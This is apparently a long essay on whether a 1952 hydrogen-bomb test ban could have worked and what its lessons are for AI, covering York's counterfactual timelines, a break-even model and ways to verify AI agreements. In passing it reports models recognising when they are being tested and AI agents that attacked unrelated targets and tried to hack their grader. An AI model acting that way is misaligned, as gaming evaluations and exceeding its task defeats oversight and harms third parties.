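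Stalin died on 5 March 1953, four months after Mike and six weeks after Eisenhower took office. If Truman had granted the Panel's request to leave the test to his successor, a new American President could have made the offer to a new Soviet government. Nobody could have planned for this in September 1952, but it makes the long delay look more valuable in hindsight.

The new leaders were easier to deal with in some respects. The Korean War had been one of the State Department's reasons for expecting nothing from disarmament talks, and Holloway considers Stalin's death the key event in ending it. Nikita Khrushchev, who became head of the party in September 1953, said he could not sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons. In March 1954 Malenkov said publicly that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization", which is hard to imagine Stalin saying.

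But Malenkov spoke eleven days after Bravo, and Khrushchev had his briefing a month after the Soviet test. Holloway finds it hard to separate the effect of Stalin's death from that of the hydrogen bomb, since the two came so close together. If a ban had prevented the tests, the new leaders would have had less reason to be frightened. They were also proud of the bomb they inherited. On 8 August 1953, four days before the Soviet test, Malenkov told the Supreme Soviet that the Americans had no monopoly of the hydrogen bomb, and in November his government ordered a more powerful version.

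Spring 1953 was therefore probably the best time to ask the Soviet Union to sign a ban, though by then it had more to give up. Its scientists were about five months from a successful test. If the United States had postponed the Mike test, both countries would have been stopping at much the same point, which would at least have made the bargain even.

### Would it have kept the bargain?

For the first few years the Soviet Union could have kept a test ban without effort. It would have been tempted to break the ban once Sakharov's bomb was ready.

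Soviet leaders would not have trusted a hydrogen bomb without a test. The 1950 decree called for one to check the theory, and in their final report in June 1953 the designers could predict the yield only as 300 kilotons, give or take 100. Beria had doubted even the successful atomic test of 1949, which he watched himself. Afterward he drove up to a physicist who had seen the American explosions at Bikini and asked, "Did that look like what you saw in 1946?" He would hardly have told Stalin that an untested hydrogen bomb was reliable. A ban would therefore have denied the Soviet Union a dependable weapon for as long as it complied, but the scientists and their supervisors would have pressed hard for permission to test for the same reason.

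In 1950 the Sarov laboratory also began work on an ordinary fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, which it finished in the first half of 1953 and never tested. The Soviet Union could have tested this bomb legally under a ban on thermonuclear tests, and it would have been roughly as powerful as the layered bomb. A government that only wanted a bigger bomb would therefore have had little reason to cheat. But the laboratory's scientific council had decided in July 1950 that the fission bomb could not replace the hydrogen bomb, because fusion offered the prospect of almost unlimited energy, which the Soviet Union would have given up under a ban.

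Fear of the American response might have deterred the Soviet Union from breaking a ban. If it had broken one in August 1953, it would have gained a 400-kiloton bomb and freed the United States to explode a 10-megaton one soon afterwards. The Soviet Union would have been worse off, but its leaders did not know that the Americans had a much better design. American negotiators could have warned them only by revealing that such a bomb was possible.

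Holloway sees a strong Soviet drive throughout the arms race to match whatever the Americans had. If he is right, the argument for cheating would have been weaker without an American hydrogen bomb. I doubt this would have restrained Stalin for long once his scientists told him they were ready. His successors are harder to judge. They stopped testing in 1958 and secretly prepared to resume, but by then both sides had hydrogen bombs and neither was being asked to give them up.

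### Would Washington have caught a breach in time?

The test of August 1953 gives a fair idea of what American analysts could have detected. By 11 September a panel that included Bethe and Fermi had finished a study of the fallout. According to Wellerstein and Geist, the panel found that the bomb had used highly enriched uranium, had produced a substantial thermonuclear reaction, and was not a two-stage design. The analysts could also estimate how much of the energy had come from fusion. Even without debris from Mike for comparison, they would probably have recognised fusion on this scale within weeks.

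Proving that the Soviet Union had broken the agreement could have been harder. About 80 per cent of the device's energy came from fission, and Bethe later called it "a big boosted fission weapon". If the agreement had exempted boosters, Soviet diplomats could have described the bomb in those words. Another American weapons designer, J. Carson Mark, was content to call it a hydrogen bomb and asked, "why not?", so a President who wanted to denounce the agreement would have had to choose between his experts.

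No such argument could have arisen about the two-stage bomb of 1955, at least at the power the Soviet Union chose. To protect people living nearby, its designers had already halved the explosion by replacing some of the fuel with inert material. A government trying to hide a test could presumably have reduced the explosion further, but it would have learned less about the full-sized weapon.

American officials had feared that they would discover a violation only after the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the layered design makes that fear more reasonable. Unlike Mike, Sakharov's device was a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and its designers had planned for mass production. The time between a first test and a usable weapon might have been much shorter than the several years York allowed. But the weapon that a Soviet test would have revealed was slightly less powerful than the American fission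 bomb King, which the ban would have permitted. The Soviet two-stage bomb was still more than two years away, and Soviet scientists worked out how to build it only after Bravo.

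## What waiting would have cost the United States

If Moscow had broken a ban, or had never agreed to one, the harm to the United States would have depended on how soon the Americans could catch up and how well their atomic bombs protected them until then. Herbert York examined both questions in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) by imagining that Truman had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice in January 1950.

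York already had a firm opinion of the arms race. Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes the preface to his book on the same subject, where he wrote that American policies had driven the race at a "substantially faster pace than was really necessary" for the country's own security. His counterfactual supports that opinion, which is a reason to check it carefully. The dates he gave make this fairly easy.

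### York's alternative histories

York assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, so renunciation fails in both of his main alternatives. In both, the Soviet programme runs as it actually did until August 1953, while the United States drops the Super but follows the rest of the committee's advice and works harder on boosters and better fission bombs. The Soviet test that month then prompts a crash American programme. York did not count the device tested, which got most of its energy from fission, as a true hydrogen bomb. The alternatives differ only in how long Soviet scientists then take to build a bomb of several megatons.

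| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb with some fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First true American hydrogen test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First true Soviet hydrogen test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
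| American position | Three years ahead | Roughly one to three years ahead | Between two months ahead and five months behind |

(York's article at one point gives August 1955 for the Soviet test in the last column, but this must be a slip, since his own chronology has November.)

York got the later American date, April 1956, by counting from the Soviet test of August 1953. He allowed a little under three years, about the time the Americans had actually taken to get from Truman's decision to Mike. He thought a delayed programme would probably have moved faster. A Soviet test would have given it broader support than the programme had in 1950. Theorists would have kept working in the meantime, and the booster test of 1951 would have provided measurements of fusion. Fast computers such as MANIAC and UNIVAC were barely running when Los Alamos planned Mike, but were in full use a year or so later.

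York expected Soviet scientists to take longer without an American example, and thought Mike had provided that example. Soviet documents suggest that Bravo helped them much more than Mike did, but in York's alternatives the Americans do not test Bravo either. His most probable alternative therefore still looks more likely than his worst one, although Soviet designers might have found the two-stage design on their own.

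York's dates are for tests, not for weapons ready for use. He allowed several years between a first test and a large stock of bombs, so in his worst case neither side would have had such a stock until the late 1950s. Production capacity would have mattered far more than a few months' difference in the date of the first test, and American capacity was much greater.

York also thought American restraint might have delayed the ideas behind the Super until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and he considered both men more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors. He put their chance of preventing the weapon at much less than even, but thought the benefit to mankind would have been great enough to clearly justify a small risk.

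### The bombs the United States already had

York's argument that the risk was small depends heavily on the American stock of fission bombs. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

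| Year | American bombs | Their total yield (megatons) | Soviet bombs (estimate) | American bombs for each Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 4 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35 | 25 | 18 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 120 | 10 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 150 | 11 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 | 12 |

The Soviet column is much less certain than the American one. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026), which charts the Federation of American Scientists' current estimates, notes that the exact numbers are secret and that researchers rely on public information, historical records and occasional leaks. CNDP also gives estimates for the United States, which for these years are 20 to 46 per cent above the official figures. Even if the true Soviet numbers were 50 per cent higher than those in the column,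 the United States would still have had more than six bombs for each Soviet one in 1953.

The number of bombs a country has is a poor measure of whether it could use them. According to Correll (2015), a former editor of Air Force Magazine, the United States had no assembled atomic bombs ready for use as late as 1947, and only a few aircraft and trained crews to deliver them. This weakens any argument based on the number of bombs in 1949. It matters less for August 1953, when the United States in York's alternative history would have needed its bombs and would have had about a thousand of them.

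The United States would also have had King, the fission bomb it tested on 16 November 1952, two weeks after Mike. Bethe had proposed it as a substitute for the Super, and it became a backup in case Mike failed. A B-36 bomber dropped King at Enewetak, and the bomb released 500 kilotons, more than thirty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. York was sure the Americans would have tested it by then anyway, and probably earlier, because the timing of the tests had depended on Mike's far more complicated equipment. So the Soviet bomb of August 1953 would have caught up with the largest American bomb but not surpassed it.

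King was much less destructive than Mike. The area of damage grows as the energy to the power 2/3, so it would take seven or eight Kings to flatten as much ground as one Mike. But a little over two would have matched the area of damage from the two-stage bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1955. King needed a great deal of highly enriched uranium, which made it extremely expensive, and the AEC produced only 90 bombs of the type. York thought only a few targets required a bomb that large.

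The table shows that the number of American bombs roughly doubled between 1953 and 1955, while their total yield rose about fortyfold. The bombs added in 1955 averaged around three megatons, six times as much as King, so hydrogen bombs must account for most of the increase. Under York's dates, that increase would have come about three years later, and for most of that time the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb of comparable power either.

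The Department of Energy figures also support York on production. The United States built 1,341 bombs in 1954 and 1955, while the Soviet stock grew by an estimated 80.

### Strauss and Teller on the danger of delay

Lewis Strauss thought Truman had decided "in the very nick of time". Bundy quotes him in The New York Review of Books arguing that if the Americans had begun only after the Soviets tested successfully, they had no reason to expect to be "accorded time to equal their accomplishment". Bundy thought this was almost surely nonsense and credited York with showing why.

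Delay would have been fatal only if the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb first, built a militarily significant number of them before the United States caught up, and then attacked or threatened a country with more than a thousand atomic bombs. Under York's timetable, the Soviets would have had little time to build that many, and the American stockpile makes an attack look reckless unless it destroyed most of the American bombers on the ground.

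That was a serious fear, and others besides Strauss had held it. Galison and Bernstein found that an official committee under the chemist Richard Tolman had warned in December 1944 that hydrogen bombs might let an enemy strike a decisive blow in a single day, before declaring war. Henry Smyth was on that committee, yet as an AEC commissioner in 1949 he advised Truman against the Super. York thought fission bombs would have been enough for national security even if the Soviet Union had got the Super first, but in his article he did not examine how many American bombers would have survived a surprise attack.

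Strauss and York also measured the lag from different Soviet tests. Strauss seems to have had the test of August 1953 in mind. By York's own estimates, the United States would not have matched it with a hydrogen bomb for another 25 to 32 months, which sounds dangerous. York measured from the Soviet two-stage test of November 1955, which leaves almost no gap. He had the better military argument, since in August 1953 the Americans would already have had a slightly larger bomb than the one the Soviets tested. But newspapers would probably have reported the lag more as Strauss did.

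Teller also feared a Soviet lead, and after Truman's announcement he recruited scientists by warning that the country might fall dangerously behind. He had given part of his reasoning in an October 1945 letter to Fermi, which Galison and Bernstein quote. If a hydrogen bomb was possible, he wrote, Americans could not prevent it and could only "retard its completion by some years". He also thought that international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the problem, which was a reason to find out whether the bomb would work.

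York could have agreed that restraint would probably gain only a few years. Teller saw little use in those years, while York thought they might have brought leaders who were more willing to bargain. Teller's optimism about the physics may also have added to his sense of urgency. In October 1944 he reported to Washington that the Super would probably become feasible a relatively short time after the first fission bomb, with about a hundred scientists and technicians. The hydrogen bomb ended up taking more than seven years and a different design. Someone who expected such quick progress in America had reason to expect it in the Soviet Union too.

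### Weak points in York's timetable

Galison and Bernstein called York's counterfactual interesting but chose not to pursue it, and Bundy accepted it on technical grounds. At least two of its assumptions are still open to doubt.

York expected the Americans to reinvent the two-stage design more or less on schedule. But Teller and Ulam's idea had come out of the work on George, the 1951 fusion experiment. York described George as a response to the Soviet atomic bomb, so a government that had renounced the Super might well have cancelled George too. Better computers and booster data would have helped the theorists later, but no one could have predicted when they would have the idea. In York's worst case, each year of delay beyond his estimate would have been another year in which only the Soviet Union had multimegaton bombs.

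York also compared an American test device with a Soviet bomb that an aircraft could already carry. Mike was far too heavy to drop, and the more practical Bravo came sixteen months later. The Soviet Union dropped its bomb of November 1955 from a Tu-16 bomber. If the Americans had still needed sixteen months between the two devices, they would have had a device like Bravo between January and August 1957. In his worst case, they would then have been 14 to 21 months behind the Soviet Union.

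York had a partial answer. Physicists had known for several years before Mike that they could replace its liquid deuterium with a solid fuel, so a programme started in 1953 might have gone straight to a usable bomb. Still, his claim that the nuclear balance would have held in the worst case relies more on the atomic stockpile and American factories than on the closeness of the test dates.

York, however, was estimating how much of its lead the United States would have lost by following the majority's advice in 1949. Under Bush's plan it would have lost much less, perhaps a year or so, because a ban in the autumn of 1952 would have stopped the Americans when Mike was nearly ready to fire.

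### The political cost of an apparent Soviet lead

Bundy thought York's argument was persuasive "technically, but not politically", because even the appearance of a Soviet breakthrough would have damaged a President who had renounced the weapon. In August 1953 Soviet leaders would have been boasting of a hydrogen bomb, and the American government would have had to reply that it had renounced that kind of bomb but owned a slightly bigger one of the older kind. This reply would have been true, but it probably would not have done much to reassure Congress. York's timetable itself depends on public alarm, because he expected a Soviet test to win broad support for a crash programme, and the same alarm would have hurt the President who had renounced the bomb.

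By then, though, Truman would have been out of office for almost seven months. Eisenhower could have blamed him for the renunciation and taken credit for reversing it. The damage would have fallen mainly on Truman's party, his reputation and the scientists who had advised him. Truman could not have counted on this in January 1950, since he did not know when a Soviet test would come or who would be President then.

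According to Correll, Khrushchev boasted after the Soviet test of November 1955 that his country had been the first to explode a hydrogen bomb from an aeroplane, and dismissed the earlier American device as "a hydrogen installation". The United States made its first such drop in May 1956, and Eisenhower won re-election by a landslide that November. His opponent, Adlai Stevenson, had proposed stopping hydrogen bomb tests, which Eisenhower called wishful thinking.

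So a President could survive the Soviets achieving at least a minor first. But Eisenhower had not renounced the hydrogen bomb, and the United States had already tested much larger bombs, so his experience is weak evidence against Bundy's argument.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much the choice between testing and offering restraint depends on the harm from delay. Let *B* be the harm to the United States of a world in which both countries have the hydrogen bomb, and assume that testing certainly leads to that world. An offer of mutual restraint has a chance *p* of winning lasting Soviet compliance, in which case neither country gets the bomb and the harm is zero. If the offer fails, both countries get the bomb anyway, and the United States suffers an additional harm *d* from having started late.

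- expected cost of testing = *B*
- expected cost of offering = (1 − *p*)(*B* + *d*)

Offering is better when (1 − *p*)(*B* + *d*) is less than *B*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *d* / (*B* + *d*)

Setting *B* at 100 gives these break-even points:

| Cost of delay, *d* | Whose view it resembles | Chance of lasting compliance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | York: a short lag, covered by atomic bombs | About 5% |
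| 25 | | 20% |
| 100 | | 50% |
| 400 | Strauss: the country might not get time to catch up | 80% |

Two advisers who both gave Moscow a one-in-ten chance of keeping its word would therefore give the President opposite advice if one put *d* at 5 and the other at 400. York saw much less than an even chance of success, which could easily justify an offer if *d* were 5 but would fall far short if it were 400. Much of the quarrel was about *d*, even when it sounded like a quarrel about trusting Stalin. Strauss certainly distrusted the Soviet government as well, and if *p* is zero then no offer is worth making. But with *d* at 5, he would have had to be more than 95 per cent sure that an offer would fail before refusing to make one.

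People also disagreed about *B*. The committee's majority, who feared a weapon of genocide, would have put it very high. Bundy was less sure, and wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that a world without hydrogen bombs would have had drawbacks, because some of them could help a sober policy of deterrence. If *B* is only 10, an offer needs a one-in-three chance of success even with York's small cost of delay.

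In the model, the United States learns of every failure at once. Undetected cheating would raise *d*, because the Americans would start catching up later.

It also leaves out domestic politics. Suppose the political damage from a failed offer adds 45 to the President's losses. With *d* at 5, the chance of success he needs rises from about 5 per cent to 33 per cent, since 50/150 is one third. So someone could accept all of York's dates and still understand why a President would refuse.

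The effect of lost momentum is harder to estimate, because it depends on how the offer failed. If Moscow had refused within two weeks, Los Alamos would have lost almost nothing. If Moscow had agreed, kept its word for three years and then tested a hydrogen bomb, many of the people who knew how to build an American one might have gone back to their universities.

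## What could play the part of the first test in AI

Bush's proposal relied on a single event, the first explosion, which neither country could skip or easily hide. An early agreement on AI would be easier to write if AI had a similar event that a developer could not avoid on the way to a dangerous capability and that a rival could see. It would also matter whether anyone could reverse that event.

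Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their most capable models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the training rewards successful attempts. The result is a set of numbers, the model's weights. The company can then test the model, use it internally and sell access to it. An agreement could draw its line at any of these steps:

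| Possible line | Does a developer need to cross it? | Can outsiders see it? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above a set amount of computing | Usually, but the amount needed keeps falling | Not reliably | Only by deleting every copy of the weights |
| Set score on a dangerous-capability test | No | Only for models they can test | Yes, by withholding or retraining the model |
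| AI doing most AI research | No, though it may save years | No | Partly, because the discoveries remain |
| Internal use of a model | Only for AI to do the company's research | No | Partly, for the same reason |
| Public release | No | Yes | Yes for a paid service, no for downloadable weights |

### Training runs

A very large training run is the closest AI equivalent to a hydrogen bomb test, because it takes a great deal of hardware and the most capable models have required such a run. But a training run produces the model itself, whereas a bomb test only showed whether a device worked. After the Mike test, the United States needed about 18 months to put a hydrogen bomb in its stockpile. A developer can copy a finished model immediately and run as many copies as it has chips for. A rival that discovered a forbidden run only when it ended would therefore have much less time to respond than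 after a bomb test.

The amount of computing needed to train a given model also keeps falling. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a model that could be trained in 2025 would have needed about 44 times as much computing in 2019. A limit on computing would have had to fall by nearly half every year to keep the same model out of reach. These experiments were small and scored on fairly easy tests. The figure for frontier models may be higher, since many improvements help more as training runs get bigger, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

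A limit on pretraining alone would also miss the gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on total computing could cover both stages, but it would still have to be lowered over time.

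### Test scores

Developers could instead agree to stop when a model reaches a set score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. This would measure the danger more directly than a count of computing operations does. But a model, unlike an untested bomb, can be used even if nobody has measured its abilities. A developer could stay under the limit by skipping the test or running it badly.

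Outsiders can test released models, but the result depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of capability. On three of them, progress was two to three times as fast after reasoning models arrived in 2024 as before. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so other abilities may not have improved as fast.

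Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This makes a good result harder to trust, a problem bomb designers did not have, but it does not prove that models hide dangerous abilities.

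### AI that builds AI

Many people worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this has begun. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Human researchers could presumably reach the same capabilities more slowly, so a developer does not strictly need to take this step. It matters because the progress that follows might outrun anyone's ability to check the results.

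But the line is hard to locate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that AI models write 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and that the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Measured by share of code, Anthropic crossed the halfway mark some time ago. But research also involves choosing experiments and judging results, and AI's share of the code does not measure its share of that work.

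Even people who agree that progress has sped up disagree about why. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the speedup. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models but AI agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 might be the same one-time gain arriving later. American analysts in 1953 could estimate from fallout how much of a Soviet bomb's energy came from fusion, but there is no agreed method for estimating how much of an AI company's progress comes from its models rather than its staff.

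### Release and internal use

Everyone can see a public release, but by then the developer already has the capability. A company can withdraw a model it runs as a paid service, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

Internal use is closer to the danger Amodei describes, since a model can help build its successor without going on sale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on the next one. Outsiders would need access to the company to know whether it had waited.

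The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), suggested a stricter rule, under which the company with the best model would not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but this is wrong because another company could use the best model to build a better one. Howard did not want a slowdown himself and offered the rule as a challenge to those who did.

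### What outsiders learned from OpenAI

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released figures that the company had kept to itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. If a model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −log *p*

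A better predictor has a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which used loss figures that OpenAI had measured for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At that rate, seven months brought as much improvement as the previous four years.

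Outsiders could not measure this change until nine months after it began, and then only because OpenAI chose to publish the figures. Pachocki wrote that publishing them took some consideration, since they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. In 1949, by contrast, an American panel took three weeks to confirm the Soviet atomic test and did not depend on Moscow to disclose it.

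The commenter gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explained the jump. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and observers already believed that the company had failed to scale up pretraining during those years. An attentive rival might therefore have guessed that something had changed, but it would not have learned the size of the change, which the parties to an agreement with a numerical limit would need to know.

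Pachocki hopes that developers will use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. But loss has several defects as a threshold for an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on the data and on how each developer divides text into pieces, so it is hard to compare companies. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

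Loss is also a poor guide to particular dangers. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. A limit slightly below GPT-5.2's loss would have allowed all of that progress. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

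Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of the company's concerns, such a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train, much as bomb designers could have kept working under Bundy's test ban.

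### Chips, inspectors and whistleblowers

Without a visible event, an agreement would need some other form of checking. Most detailed proposals start with the specialised chips that large training runs require. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the work a country declared was what it claimed to be, and that there was no large undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The report describes six ways to do this:

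| Method | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; older chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Possible on existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Analysts check whether declared work accounts for all the computing used | Possible on existing chips, but sensors and secure equipment still need developing |
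| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistent accounts | Simple and familiar; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Already familiar; results are uncertain and hard to share |

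Baker and colleagues think the three methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. A cheat could probably get around the three technical methods until developers and governments had done much more research, built the equipment and let experts try to defeat it. They are optimistic about the long run and find a plausible answer to every obstacle they identify, but many of those answers depend on technology that nobody has yet built or tested under pressure.

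Of the six, only national intelligence could work without the other country's cooperation, as American sampling flights did in 1949. The others require access to a country's chips or people. In that respect, verifying an AI agreement would be more like the Baruch Plan than Bush's proposal, because a suspicious government would have to let inspectors in.

Hidden data centres are particularly hard to find, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips instead. An earlier report, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), also proposes sending inspectors to chip factories and stationing some permanently at certain sites. It cites a nuclear arms treaty under which inspectors count the warheads on deployed missiles. Counting chips would similarly show how much computing a country could do, but not whether the chips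 had trained a forbidden model or run an ordinary business service. To determine that, inspectors would still have to examine training records.

Waiting could make verification harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks to withstand highly capable AI systems trying to defeat them. If so, governments should set up verification before anyone develops the capability they fear.

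Companies may accept inspectors more readily than Stalin would have. In September Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called this the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have seen the loss figures in February. But such access is possible only where the company agrees or its government requires it, and it would not reassure US officials about a secret Chinese laboratory.

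### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Writers on AI use nuclear history for different purposes. The historian Nic Lewis draws a comparison with September 1945, when the atomic bomb already existed. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons only as a technology that changes all of politics. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a serious scare can make rivals cooperate quickly. None of these comparisons depends on AI having a first test, so the lack of one does not refute them.

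EM360Tech objects that training runs can be harder to detect than missile silos or nuclear facilities, and that the same data centres do both ordinary and frontier work. This counts against copying Bush's plan. Amodei used banking as a precedent for his evaluators because bank supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff they oversee.

The two technologies also differ in what restraint would cost. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee considered the Super only as a weapon and could recommend giving it up without depriving anyone of a medicine. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Let *c* be the benefits a country loses if mutual restraint succeeds. In the earlier break-even model, with *p* as the chance of lasting compliance, *B* as the harm if both sides have the technology and *d* as the cost of a late start, the expected cost of making an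 offer becomes:

*pc* + (1 − *p*)(*B* + *d*)

As long as *c* is smaller than *B*, the offer is worth making if:

*p* > *d* / (*B* + *d* − *c*)

If *B* is 100 and *d* is 5, lost benefits (*c*) of 80 raise the required chance of success from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent. A short pause or a limit on one dangerous ability would keep *c* small, but halting all large training runs would not.

Private companies with investors to satisfy build the leading models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few unrestrained companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it down. Rivals might therefore suspect that an offer from the leader is meant to protect its lead, much as Moscow might have suspected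 of an American offer. But a government can order companies on its own territory to stop, admit inspectors or publish data, while no authority could give such orders to the United States and the Soviet Union.

The number of developers is a further obstacle. Two governments could have settled the question of the hydrogen bomb in 1952. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa calls a slowdown "literally impossible" and expects Elon Musk to refuse even if China is left out. He is too certain, since Karpf reports that Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, but an agreement does become harder to keep as participants are added. If each participant independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all do is 81 per cent with two participants and only 35 per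 cent with ten. The cost of large training runs helps by limiting how many participants matter.

Weights are also much easier to steal than a bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a hydrogen bomb design that would not have worked. A spy who copied a model's weights would deliver a finished product that needed only enough chips to run. A country that builds a dangerous model first may therefore also arm its rival, which is a reason for both to hold back. But an agreement not to build that model is useless once a copy has leaked.

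The difference between AI and the hydrogen bomb that most favors an early offer is that AI may endanger its builder. Nobody in 1949 feared that the Super would choose its own targets. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he worries that a more capable group with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. In the earlier example of an unconditional promise, the rival had a reason to build because it valued sole possession at 10 and mutual abstention at 6. A one-in-five chance of a disaster that would lower its payoff by 30 would reduce the value of sole possession to 4, and the rival would then hold back even if the promise were unconditional. But the rival has to believe in the danger, and it may do so only after an accident.

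If the danger crosses borders, a country that abstains alone gains little protection, because another country's uncontrolled system could still harm it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Strauss and McMahon had a similar fear about the Super, but Amodei, unlike them, still wants to slow his own side down.

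Amodei also disagrees with Bundy about timing. Bundy thought a ban on the hydrogen bomb had its best chance before anyone knew how to build one. Amodei argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The delay the Panel wanted in 1952 would have been useful even without a hydrogen bomb to study. If AI researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe, the earliest offer to slow down may not be the most useful one, even if it is the easiest to keep.

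## Offers of mutual restraint in AI and the answers to them

People have already proposed several kinds of restraint in AI, and companies and governments have answered some of them. These five cover most of the range:

| Proposal | What it would stop | Condition | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause policy, dropped in February 2026 | The company's own training of more powerful models | Applied if its safeguards fell behind, without waiting for rivals | Mainly the company |
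| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | All development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Not stated |
| Amodei's call to slow down, September 2026 | Nothing outright, but progress would be slower | Most of it depends on other companies and governments | Evaluators working inside the companies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing | None | Auditors and company boards |
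| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Nothing by name | Agreement among governments | Independent experts |

In 1949 the General Advisory Committee divided over whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet response. Some of the AI proposals instead make restraint depend on evidence that the technology is safe. Nobody on the committee suggested waiting until scientists had made the Super safe, because its purpose was destruction.

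### A prohibition until it is safe

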